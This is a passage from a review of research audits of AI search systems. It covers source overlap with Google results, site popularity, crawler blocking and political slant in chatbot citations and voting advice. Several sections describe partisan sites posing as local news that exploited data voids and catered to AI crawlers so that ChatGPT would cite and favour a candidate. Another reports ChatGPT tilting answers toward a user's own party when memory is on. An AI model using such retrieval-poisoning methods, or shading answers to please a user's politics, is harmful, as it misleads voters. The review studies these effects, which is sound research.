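Here $A_d$ is the share of the top $d$ pages that the two lists have in common, and $p$ sets how quickly the weight falls as $d$ increases. If two lists contain the same three pages in opposite order, their Jaccard similarity is 1, but $A_1$ is 0 and $A_2$ is 1/2, so their RBO is below 1.

Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) used both measures in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*. On 7 and 8 December 2025, they ran 11,500 queries, including ordinary searches, shopping queries and debate questions. They compared Google's organic results with AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 7,439 queries where all three returned sources. AI Overviews and organic results had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.18. Each list had about nine pages, so the two typically shared just under three. Gemini's average similarity was 0.16 with the organic results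 and 0.11 with AI Overviews, although Google makes both Gemini and AI Overviews.

Random variation can't explain most of the difference, since two runs of the same 100 queries produced sets of AI Overview sources with a similarity of 0.66. But ordinary search engines also disagree with each other. Measured by RBO, AI Overviews were closer to Google's organic results (0.23 on the full set of queries) than Bing's organic results were (0.14 on those 100 queries).

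A figure in *Answer Bubbles* (March 2026) seems to contradict the low overlap. Huang, Goyal and colleagues sent 11,000 real Google queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, to Google and to GPT-4o-mini with and without web search. AI Overviews and organic results shared 68% of their 100 most common sites. If this is a Jaccard score, as their method implies, about 81 sites were on both lists.

The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues counted sites across all queries, while Grossman and colleagues compared pages one query at a time. Suppose the organic results for a question about Simone Biles contain only a Wikipedia page, and the AI Overview cites only ESPN. For a question about LeBron James, the two sites are swapped. The overlap is zero for each question, but across both questions each system has used the same two sites once. Two systems can also use different articles from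 the same site. So AI Overviews and organic results rely on much the same large sites, but they usually offer different pages for a given question. GPT-4o-mini with search used a more distinct set of sites, and its top 100 overlapped with Google's organic top 100 by only 25%.

The same data can look quite different depending on how overlap is measured. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,611 health questions on Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. AI Overviews cited 44% of the top five organic results, but the study's page counts give a Jaccard similarity of about 0.20.

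### Where the other pages come from

In September 2025, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues ran 4,706 queries on Google and five AI search systems for *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), and collected the top 100 organic results for each query. More than 40% of the pages that AI Overviews cited were not among those results. AI Overviews may draw on results further down Google's ranking than people do, but going as far as the 100th result would not account for these pages.

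Google's query fan-out may explain the low overlap between the pages that AI Overviews cite and the visible search results. If the system splits a question into several narrower searches, a page can rank first for one of them but not rank for the user's original query. An AI Overview might then closely follow Google's rankings for queries the user never typed, and inherit any bias in those rankings. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence that AI search avoids the biases of search rankings. Outside researchers can't test this explanation without seeing the extra queries.

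The sources also change quickly. Kirsten and colleagues ran the same queries twice, about two months apart, and found that the two sets of organic results were 45% similar, while the two sets of AI Overview sources were only 18% similar. An audit of AI search may therefore go out of date sooner than an audit of ordinary search.

### Popular and obscure sites

Grossman and colleagues measured popularity with Tranco, a public ranking of websites in which 1 is the most popular. The table shows how often each system's sources came from the 1,000 most popular sites:

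| | Organic results | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |
| First source only | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |

Gemini relied on popular sites much less than organic search did. Overall, AI Overviews relied on them almost as much as organic search did, but put them first less often. The order affects which publishers people notice, since an AI Overview shows only three sources until the user asks for more. Nobody outside Google knows whether the model gives the first source more weight, so the order may not affect the text.

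Kirsten and colleagues found that Perplexity's Sonar typically cited sites less popular than those in Google's organic results, while GPT-4o with a search tool typically cited more popular ones. The median Tranco rank, where a lower number means a more popular site, was 2,352 for Google's organic results, 5,647 for Sonar and 1,124 for GPT-4o.

However, the GPT-4o figure is hard to compare with the others. The medians cover only sites in Tranco's top million, which leaves out 19% of GPT-4o's sites and 11% of the organic ones. Searching was also optional for GPT-4o, and it searched so rarely that its median number of links per query was zero. Its figure therefore covers only the queries for which it cited anything, while Sonar searched every time. Comparing the systems only on queries for which all of them searched would be fairer.

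One large study found the opposite for AI Overviews. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries across 243 countries in 2024 and again in 2025. AI Overviews linked to the 1,000 most visited sites significantly more than ordinary search did, and to obscure sites significantly less. The queries, countries and dates all differ from Grossman's, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Grossman's overall gap for AI Overviews was only 1.3 percentage points, so a small change could reverse it. The evidence that AI search favours less popular sites is fairly good for Gemini and Sonar, but mixed for AI Overviews.

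### Official sites, forums and YouTube

A site's type may matter more for bias than its popularity. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and Gemini were less likely than organic search to cite government and educational institutions, even after accounting for popularity. Both cited YouTube, which Google owns, more often. For Agnoli's health questions, AI Overviews favoured commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, while organic results had more pages from government health services and academic hospitals. The AI Overviews' sources also scored lower on four of six credibility criteria, such as whether a page names a qualified author, but the differences were small.

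Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, seem to have found that AI Overviews cite more credible sites than those in the rest of the first page of results. They ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and scored sites for credibility from 0 to 1. The cited sites averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the rest of the first page.

Xu and colleagues counted every link on the search results page, about 32 on average, and half of these led to social media, forums and video sites. When they compared AI Overviews with only the top three links for the same query, the links scored 0.75 and the AI Overviews 0.74. So the sources AI Overviews cite score higher than the page's links overall, but not higher than the links people see first. The scores cover only about 60% of the AI Overviews' citations and half of the other links.

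Wikipedia was the most cited site in every system that Huang and colleagues tested, but it appeared less often in AI search citations than in ordinary search results. It was in the organic results for 81% of queries, in GPT-4o-mini's citations for 49% and in AI Overviews for 28%. Google showed an AI Overview for only 58% of the queries. If the 28% includes queries without one, Wikipedia appeared in about half of the AI Overviews, still well below 81%. The drop was proportionally larger for Reddit, which appeared in organic results for 42% of queries and in AI Overviews for 7%. GPT-4o-mini cited almost no social media or forums.

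A different set of sources may have different biases rather than fewer. Dropping Reddit threads about women drivers would probably remove some crude stereotypes, but it could also remove accounts from people who have faced those stereotypes, which an encyclopedia is unlikely to include. These audits classify sites by popularity, type and credibility. None scored the cited pages for stereotypes, so they can't show whether the text AI search uses is more or less biased than the pages Google ranks.

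### Which cited pages the answer resembles

Huang and colleagues also examined whether answers draw evenly on the pages they cite. For 1,100 queries per system, they split the answers into single factual claims. A language model then estimated how likely it was that some passage of each cited page supported each claim. They averaged these estimates for each page and compared the result with the average for all the pages cited in the same answer:

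$$\text{over-use of page }k=p_k-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_j$$

Here $p_k$ is the average for page $k$, and $K$ is the number of cited pages. Suppose an answer cites a Wikipedia article that supports 60% of its claims, a newspaper that supports 45% and a Reddit thread that supports 30%. The average across the three pages is 45%, so the answer over-uses Wikipedia by 15 percentage points and under-uses Reddit by the same amount.

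AI Overviews over-used Wikipedia by 5.4 points, and GPT-4o-mini over-used it by 2.6. AI Overviews under-used social media and forums by 22 points, so a Reddit thread can appear in the list of sources even though little in the answer matches it. This makes the answer look as if it draws on a wider range of people than it does.

Part of this may come from the scoring method, which uses the best-matching passage on each page and so gives long pages more chances to match. In a smaller sample, AI Overviews seemed to under-use short pages by about 22 points, but the gap shrank to 1 point when the score averaged over all passages instead. The researchers report this check only for page length. Wikipedia articles tend to be long and forum posts short, so the results for those sites might shrink too.

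A match also doesn't prove that the model used the page, since it may have learned the same facts from Wikipedia in training.

### Fewer hedging words

Search also made GPT-4o-mini's answers sound less tentative. Words such as "maybe" or "perhaps" made up about 25 of every 1,000 words without search and 15 with it. The figure for Google's AI Overviews was 10, but they use a different model, so search may not account for the whole difference.

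Even that figure overstates the change. GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 87 words without search and 140 with it, so they contained about two tentative words in either case. Search mostly added other text. AI Overviews averaged 83 words and contained fewer than one tentative word.

Words such as "always" and "never" fell by 30% in GPT-4o-mini's answers with search and were 50% less common in AI Overviews, although Huang and colleagues write that search preserved the language of confidence. Hedging fell somewhat more, so the balance did shift towards certainty, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

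Fewer hedges can be an improvement, since a model that has looked up a film's release date does not need to write "perhaps". The researchers did not test whether the answers needed the hedges they lacked. Missing hedges would be more serious on a contested question such as the minimum wage, because readers could take one side's argument as settled fact.

### Debate questions and politicians

Grossman and colleagues included 1,000 debate questions, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights. On these questions, 33.4% of AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Some of these answers may have presented both sides further down. The researchers did not report which political side the openings favoured, so the figures don't measure political slant.

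The links in ordinary search results often give different answers to the same question. Kirsten and colleagues asked questions that have a yes, no or mixed answer, such as whether two Spanish provinces share a border. All of the top ten organic results gave the same kind of answer in only 16% of cases, while the AI systems gave a plain yes or no 74% of the time. When the researchers repeated a question five minutes later, between 9% and 27% of the AI answers changed between yes, no and mixed, even with the randomness setting at its minimum where the system allowed it.

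Grossman and colleagues also asked what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. Google showed an AI Overview for 93.8% of these queries, compared with only 7.5% of the trending political queries in Xu's data. The wording probably explains much of the gap, since questions in Xu's data produced AI Overviews 65% of the time and other queries 10%. Google may also hold AI Overviews back while news is developing.

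For the queries about politicians, AI Overviews and Gemini both cited government sites such as congress.gov less often than organic search did. Sites rated as having questionable credibility made up 10.6% of the rated organic results, 11.4% of the rated AI Overview sources and 15.0% of Gemini's. The gap between AI Overviews and organic search is only 0.8 percentage points, and only about half of the sources had a rating.

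### Pages written by AI

AI search sometimes cites pages written by language models. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their ordinary websites. They could extract text from 19,154 of the 26,266 cited pages. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, classified about 16% of these as AI-generated.

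The share of AI-generated pages was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. This ranking is less certain than it looks because ChatGPT's 7.3% matches 765 AI-generated pages out of all 10,453 it cited, including those the researchers could not read. The share among the pages they could read must be higher.

In the researchers' tests, Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts. It failed to flag 31% of 105 recent articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text. If all of those articles were AI-generated, the 16% may be too low. All 200 human texts date from before ChatGPT's release, so the test doesn't show how Pangram classifies an article that a person wrote and then polished with AI.

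AI-generated pages could carry one model's stereotypes into other models' answers. For example, a model that tends to describe secretaries as women might write a careers page, which an AI search system then retrieves and cites as outside evidence. This is only a possibility, because Allaham and Diakopoulos did not test the pages for bias or accuracy. They also did not compare AI search with ordinary search. Google's organic results might contain just as many AI-generated pages, in which case the cause would be how common these pages are on the web, not how AI systems choose sources.

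The AI-generated pages were spread across many sites, and two thirds of these sites had only one. A developer who blocked the 35 sites with the most AI-generated pages would remove only a quarter of those pages.

### Publishers that block AI crawlers

AI systems may also miss popular sites because the publishers block their use. Websites can use a robots.txt file to tell Google not to use their pages for training Gemini or for supporting its answers. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, *The New York Times*, Reuters and *Nature*, that appeared in both organic results and AI Overviews but never in Gemini's citations. All 21 had opted out, as had Facebook, Yelp and several other large sites that Gemini never cited.

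Gemini's sources are less popular than Google's partly because many popular sites are unavailable to it, so its ranking may favour obscure sites less than its citations suggest.

AI Overviews also cited the blocking sites less than organic search did, even after the researchers accounted for popularity and type of site, although Google says the blocking setting does not affect AI Overviews. The blocking sites may differ in some other way, such as having more paywalls, or the setting may have an indirect effect that Google has not described.

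Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites that publish misinformation do. In the UK, the think tank IPPR found in *Revealed* that the BBC was missing entirely from ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers to news queries, partly because of unclear rules on access. If the outlets that block crawlers also differ politically from those that don't, blocking could skew the political balance of the available news before any ranking takes place.

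### Whether the citations shaped the answer

A citation shows that a system exposed its users to a source, but not that the source influenced the text. Different sources can also lead to similar answers. Kirsten and colleagues used a language model to list the main ideas in each result and found that AI answers and organic results shared 60% to 68% of those ideas, far more than one would guess from the overlap in pages.

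Grossman and colleagues provide some evidence that sources shape the text of AI answers. They made trivial changes to 200 queries, such as writing "U.S." for "United States", and compared the answers before and after. AI Overviews whose sources changed more also tended to change more in wording, with a correlation of 0.62. However, the new wording of the queries could have changed both the sources and the text.

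The evidence from health questions suggests the opposite. About 9% of the AI Overviews that Agnoli and colleagues collected had no citations, and these scored about the same on doctors' marking criteria as those with citations (40% and 39% of the available points). Among the AI Overviews with citations, those better supported by the cited pages were no more accurate. The cited pages supported only an estimated 57% of the cited statements that the researchers could check.

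Agnoli and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The pages may be out of date or disagree with medical consensus, the model may rely mainly on what it learned in training, or Google's system may write the answer and then look for matching sources. In the last two cases, changing which pages rank highly would alter the citations but leave much of the answer unchanged. The researchers did not collect Gemini's answers to the same questions without search, which they would need to tell these explanations apart.

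## Audits of political sources and political answers

In politics, as in health, a citation doesn't prove that the source shaped the answer. But researchers have studied political sources much more than political answers, partly because links are easier to count than viewpoints.

### The news that AI search cites

Yang analysed 24,069 conversations from AI Search Arena, a website where people ask two AI search models the same question and can vote for the better answer. The conversations took place between March and May 2025 and involved 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The answers contained 366,087 citations, 9% of which were to news outlets.

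Yang scored outlets by who shared their links on Twitter, from −1 (only Democrats) to +1 (only Republicans), as Robertson, Jiang and colleagues did in their audit of Google. Yang's scores are newer and come from over 1.5 million users matched to their voter registrations. Yang counted outlets below −0.33 as left-leaning, those above +0.33 as right-leaning and the rest as centre. A separate quality score, from 0 to 1, combines several sets of ratings by fact-checkers, researchers and companies. Yang counted outlets above 0.5 as high quality.

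The table shows shares of each provider's news citations:

| Provider | 20 most cited outlets | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 67.3% | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 31.9% | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 28.5% | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

The table swaps the centre shares that Yang's text gives for Google and Perplexity, because Google's three shares would otherwise add up to 102%.

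Right-leaning outlets are almost absent from the citations. Left-leaning ones outnumber them by about 20 to 1 for Perplexity and 48 to 1 for OpenAI. Most citations are to centre outlets, but that category is broad enough to include *The New York Times*, CNN and *The Guardian*, so a system that cited only those three would look neutral in this table. An average score would show whether the centre outlets lean one way as a group.

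Five of OpenAI's 20 most cited outlets count as left-leaning, but three of them are the Spanish newspaper *El País*, the French *Le Monde* and the Russian news site RBC. These three received nearly two thirds of the left-leaning citations in that top 20. Their scores are based on which Americans shared their links on Twitter, which is a poor guide to where they stand in Spanish, French or Russian politics. The sharing data also end in 2022.

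Most of the questions weren't about politics. Many concerned technology, sport or entertainment, and Yang found no significant link between a question's topic and the share of left-leaning news in the answer. These systems may therefore lean left whatever the topic, but the data included few political questions, so the analysis could have missed a difference.

These figures also don't show whether AI search leans further left than ordinary search. Jaidka and Furniturewala (2025), whose study Yang summarises, compared the two by sending over 80,000 queries about 11 countries with elections to Google News and to a tool that combined GPT-4o with a news search service. The AI tool leaned slightly less to the left than Google News, though it returned more low-quality and irrelevant articles. It seems more to have inherited a lean from search than amplified it, at least for a tool whose makers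 chose where its news came from.

### Concentration and what users notice

OpenAI's models relied on few outlets. Reuters alone received 22.8% of their news citations and the Associated Press (AP) 12.2%. Yang also measured concentration with the Gini index:

$$G=\frac{\text{average gap between two outlets}}{2\times\text{average citations per outlet}}$$

The gap is the average difference in citations between two cited outlets, taken over every possible pair, including each outlet paired with itself. The index is 0 when all cited outlets receive the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one outlet receives nearly all of them. OpenAI scored 0.83, Perplexity 0.77 and Google 0.69.

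The index can be misleading because it leaves out outlets that a system never cites. A system that cites ten outlets ten times each scores 0. If it also cites ten small outlets once each, its score rises to 0.41, although it now uses a wider range of sources. This probably explains why Perplexity scored higher than Google. Perplexity cited 1,430 outlets, many only once or twice, while Google cited 881. OpenAI's citations are the most concentrated by either measure.

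Users didn't seem to mind which outlets they got. Yang took 1,534 votes between two answers that both cited news and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which predicts the winner from differences between the answers. With a single feature, it is

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(x_A-x_B)}}$$

where $x$ might be the share of an answer's news citations that go to left-leaning outlets. If $\beta$ is zero, that share makes no difference to the vote. None of the coefficients for political leaning or quality differed significantly from zero, while people clearly preferred longer answers.

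This is only weak evidence that users are indifferent to right-leaning news, because such outlets made up about 1% of news citations and users almost never had the chance to vote for an answer with more of them. The result for quality fits an experiment by Li and Aral that Yang cites, in which adding citations increased people's trust even when the citations were invalid or irrelevant. A company that tuned its search to user votes would have little reason to correct a slant in its sources.

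### Sources for fact-checking

The same lean appears with political questions. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge about 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Two GPT-4o models with search mostly cited reliable, left-leaning sources. PolitiFact, which scores −0.3 on the Twitter-based scale, was cited most, but the pattern remained when the researchers excluded it. Google's Gemini models almost never gave a link.

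DeVerna and colleagues also compared models with and without search. They used macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives all six ratings equal weight and has a maximum of 1. Search raised the score by 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini, but lowered it for Gemini.

Search had a large effect on the political answers, but it did not necessarily change their slant. Nearly half of the GPT models' answers linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim being tested, so much of the improvement may come from looking up the verdict. The test also treats PolitiFact's ratings as the truth. If those ratings leaned left, a model that copied them would score higher while leaning further left.

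### Five models and 35 Senate races

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, several teams tested newer models on questions that voters might ask. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same question about each of the 35 Senate races every day from 17 October to 3 November. They recorded over 15,750 answers, or about five per model for each race and day.

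Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when asked about the same race on the same day. Some of this difference is chance, since a single AI search system also changes its sources between runs. But the models also searched for different things. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in 6%, while GPT and Gemini barely searched for polls and concentrated on positions.

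About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth went to candidates' campaign sites. Over half of Claude's went to news outlets, and it hardly ever cited government or campaign sites. The news outlet cited most often differed by model: AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and *The New York Times* for Grok. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on election results, more often than any site that averages polls.

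An audience score for news outlets would miss much of this. If GPT takes a candidate's position on taxes from the candidate's own website, the answer may repeat campaign material without citing any partisan newspaper. That might be fair if GPT uses both candidates' sites equally, but it would be less fair if only one candidate has published a detailed plan.

In May 2026, the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), about 36% of the answers on elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% figure combines three kinds of failure, so it doesn't measure political bias alone.

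### Partisan sites that pose as local news

Some of the sites that chatbots cite are political projects that look like local newspapers. The practice is older than AI search. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the Tow Center at Columbia University began studying it in 2019 and has tracked Metric Media, a network of more than 1,200 sites that claims to make up for the decline of local papers. Conservative groups were better known for the tactic, but Columbia Journalism Review (2024) notes that it has spread across the political spectrum and describes a similar site that promoted Democrats in local races.

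In September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published an audit in Politico of seven chatbots. The prompts involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning partisan news sites. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. The text of 7.7% of the answers named no source except a partisan site.

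NewsGuard built the prompts around the twelve sites, so the 48.2% isn't an estimate for election questions in general. The ranking of the chatbots is also rough, because it is based on only 24 answers from each. ChatGPT cited the sites in 17 of its answers (70.8%) and Grok in 7 (29.2%). NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells a browser extension that shows its reliability ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

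Readers can rarely identify such a site from its name alone. *The Alaska Independent* belongs to the left-leaning network American Independent Media, and *The Alaska Navigator* belongs to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group. The *Juneau Independent*, which reported on both, is an unrelated local news outlet.

A month later, the American broadcaster NPR tested ChatGPT on close races for the House of Representatives. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) summarises NPR's findings. Someone had set up 37 related websites on 15 September. Ten of them looked like local news outlets, and each of the ten promoted one Democrat. The *Kalamazoo Beacon*, for instance, had published 16 stories, all about the Michigan candidate Sean McCann. NPR could not identify who ran the sites.

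When NPR asked which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed McCann first, described his published plan as the most detailed, and cited the *Beacon*. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its answers to NPR's 37 questions. Gemini never cited it, and it did not appear on Google's first page of results or in Google's AI Overviews.

NPR asked each question only once, so the exact share could easily have been higher or lower. After hearing back from OpenAI, NPR ran one query five times, and ChatGPT cited the *Beacon* every time, which suggests that the citations weren't due to chance, at least for that query.

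In this case, AI search clearly departed from the rankings of an ordinary search engine and used worse sources. Google's results may have been clean partly because the company had already intervened. In early October, VisionHeight, the security firm that identified the network, had found at least one of the sites on Google's first page, ranked above the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Google said it had detected a policy violation and acted on it.

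### How sixteen stories can fill the top places

A few new pages have little effect on the results of a broad query. If 10,000 independent pages discuss affordability as an election issue and a campaign adds 16 of its own, a system that picks relevant pages at random would choose a campaign page about once in 600 picks. The effect is much larger if the question is about one candidate's plan in one district and local papers have published only four relevant pages. The campaign's 16 pages would then make up 80% of the total, and a system that picks five pages at random would choose four campaign pages on average.

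Researchers call such a gap in the supply a data void. It removes much of the advantage that links give to established sites because, as Fortunato and colleagues explained, even an obscure page can rank near the top when few pages match a query. A newspaper with thousands of links can't compete with that page if it never wrote about the plan.

The wording of the pages can add to this. Many of the stories in NPR's test were written as questions and answers, so they probably resembled what voters would ask. Retrievers tend to favour pages that repeat the name in a query, and in Wan and colleagues' experiment, most models' answers agreed more often with passages close in meaning to the question. The sites also allowed many AI crawlers and listed their articles in a plain-text file made for language models, which most websites don't have.

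A void can also occur when local papers have covered a race but a system can't read their coverage because they charge for access or block AI crawlers. A journalist at Poynter (2024) asked ChatGPT's new search tool whom to vote for, and it returned recommendations on Florida's ballot amendments from the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Poynter noted that local newsrooms had largely missed out on deals with AI companies.

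NOTUS reports that two former analytics chiefs of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign built a tool that records what chatbots tell voters and which sources they use. A study described in NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* found that models repeat a party's message more coherently when campaign pages, official records and news coverage all frame an issue the same way, and it recommended that candidates make their positions on particular issues clearer online. Lawfare describes foreign state propaganda outlets that imitate real media and write for search engines, often to get false claims into AI models.

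Publishing plans on a campaign website is ordinary politics. The *Beacon*'s stories may have described McCann's plan accurately, but they were deceptive because they hid who wrote them. If a chatbot turns a page that reads like an advertisement into a neutral summary, it removes another clue about who wrote it.

### The same sources, a different slant

None of these audits shows that partisan sources make answers partisan. Even in NPR's repeated test, ChatGPT cited the *Beacon* all five times but described McCann as having the most detailed plan in only some of the answers.

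*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an experiment from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, found a slant in ChatGPT's answers that sources don't seem to explain. Researchers recruited 160 people in five states with close Senate races and used a browser extension to send election questions through each person's own ChatGPT account, twice with the memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, from Anthropic and OpenAI, then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing the memory setting.

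With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, or a little under 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The researchers found no substantial difference in the sources, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised. ChatGPT told users how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to questions asking for voting advice.

The effect is tiny, and the analysis is preliminary. The AI judges may also be biased, although a bias that applied equally to both settings would cancel out. Still, the result shows that an audit of citations alone can miss a change in slant, and that an audit from a fresh account may not match what a long-time user sees. Tang and colleagues found something similar at the earlier retrieval stage, where retrievers slightly favoured articles that shared the politics of a query.

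### Japan's Communist Party, with and without search

To find out how search affects a model's political answers, researchers need to ask it the same questions with search on and off. Miyazaki and Hall (2026) did this in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* as a follow-up to a larger test during Japan's February 2026 election.

In the main test, researchers sent 36,300 prompts in Japanese from invented voters to five systems with search: GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast. Each prompt asked the system to choose one of eleven parties. Most prompts also gave the voter's opinion on one of twelve issues, such as nuclear power, while a control group of prompts gave no opinion.

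In the control group, four of the five systems recommended the Japanese Communist Party less than 2% of the time. When the voter opposed changing Japan's pacifist constitution, the party's share of recommendations rose by between 37 and 98 percentage points. Two other left-wing parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, held equally left-wing positions on the constitution, so policy alone can't explain why the systems recommended the Communists in particular. In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026), an essay on the same study, Hall notes that the party held only about 0.9% of the seats in the lower house.

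Miyazaki and Hall trace the pattern to the sources. The party's website, which includes its newspaper *Akahata*, is free to read and was among the most cited sites. Major Japanese newspapers, by contrast, restrict AI crawlers. When the researchers asked models to sort web addresses into news and public relations, the models reliably identified the major newspapers as news but sometimes labelled party pages as news too. *Akahata* looks like a newspaper and describes itself as one, so calling it news isn't plainly wrong.

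The citations fit this explanation only loosely. Party websites were the largest group of sources in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers. For the version of Grok that searched only the web, national newspapers were the largest group in 48% of answers, and the most cited site was the business paper *Nikkei*. Yet Grok favoured the Communists more. Across the twelve left-leaning opinions, stating one raised the party's share by an average of 60 points for Grok and 53 for GPT-5 Mini.

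The comparison with search switched off is a more direct test. In March 2026, Miyazaki and Hall repeated the experiment on four newer models. The table shows how many percentage points a left-leaning opinion added to the Communist Party's share:

| Model | With search | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 | 60 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 42 |

Without search, the fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused to answer 96 of 100 prompts. Search made little difference for the other three. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, only four of them without an opinion, so differences of a few points are not meaningful. But if live search results had caused most of the effect, removing them should have reduced it a lot.

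Among the older models, the effect without search was about the same or slightly stronger for GPT-4o Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, but much weaker for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Search therefore seems to have strengthened the preference in two of the seven models that gave usable answers both with and without it. Training is a better explanation for the preference in the other five.

The party's open website may still be the original cause. Developers collect training text from the web, and if newspapers block their crawlers while a party doesn't, the party's material could shape a model before it runs a search. Alternatively, the models may link left-wing opinions with the word "communist". Switching off search can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does suggest that better search results alone would not fix the newest models' recommendations.

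A much larger apparent effect of search, in Grok 4.20, is measured against a baseline of only four prompts, none of which stated an opinion. Compared with that baseline, stating a right-leaning opinion lowered the model's recommendations of the governing Liberal Democratic Party by 33 points with search on and raised them by 29 with search off. Two or three different answers to the baseline prompts could account for most of this reversal. The researchers also ran the test after the election, when a search could reveal who had won.

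### When the search covers different material

Two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast used the same model, but one searched only the web and the other also searched X (formerly Twitter). X was the second version's most cited site, yet no party's share of the recommendations changed by more than 2 points. Reiwa gained the most, at 1.9 points, and the Communists lost 1.0.

On single issues, however, the answers changed a lot. Opposing nuclear power raised the Communist Party's share by 91 points in the web version and by 67 in the version with X. For voters who wanted less defence spending, the effect was larger with X, at 87 points compared with 74. Each figure rests on about 300 answers, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. The changes largely cancelled out in the overall shares, so anyone who looked only at those would miss them.

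This is the best evidence from a deployed system that a change in sources can change political answers. Miyazaki and Hall did not score the retrieved posts for their politics, so their study doesn't show whether the answers moved in the direction of the new sources. The instructions also differed slightly, since one prompt mentioned X. Every prompt asked for a single party, so a small preference could decide the whole answer. Answers that describe several parties would probably change less.

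Refusals can also bias political advice. GPT-5 Mini declined to name a party for 21% of voters with right-leaning opinions and 16% of those with left-leaning ones. It declined for 38% of voters who wanted fewer foreign workers. An audit that counted only recommendations would miss this difference.

A model's political advice can favor the right, though one would probably predict the opposite from the American citation data alone. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy views of 6,022 Germans and asked which party each should support. They compared its advice with a formula that picks the party closest to each voter's views, with extra weight on the issues the voter cares about most. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and it hardly ever recommended the left-wing parties Die Linke and BSW.

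### Whether reliability explains the lean

A system that favours reliable outlets will lean left if more of those outlets have Democratic audiences. This is the usual defence of left-leaning citations, and it also applies to Google's rankings. DeVerna and colleagues raise this possibility but do not settle whether it is correct.

Yang's figures support half of the argument. OpenAI had the highest share of high-quality news and the lowest share of right-leaning news, while Perplexity had the reverse. A quality filter that removes right-leaning outlets would produce this pattern, though three providers are a very small sample. But OpenAI also cited the fewest left-leaning outlets, because so many of its citations went to Reuters and AP. A quarter of Google's citations went to left-leaning outlets, which high quality doesn't require.

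The argument also depends on who rates the outlets. DeVerna and colleagues got similar results with a second list of ratings, so the pattern doesn't come from NewsGuard alone. The second list isn't fully independent, though, because it combines several sets of ratings, including NewsGuard's. Agreement among professional fact-checkers also won't reassure a conservative who thinks they share a political outlook.

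Reliability is a better reason for choosing sources on some questions than on others. A reader who asks how many jobs a minimum wage law eliminated needs accurate figures, whoever publishes them. To judge whether the law was worth it, the reader also needs to know what each side values, and ten accurate outlets with similar audiences may all leave out the same argument.

In the races that NewsGuard tested, left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of chatbot answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. Reliability can't explain the imbalance, because all the sites NewsGuard looked for were partisan and half were right-leaning. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more often during the period. If the chatbots cited articles from both sides at the same average rate, a side with three times as many articles would get three times as many citations.
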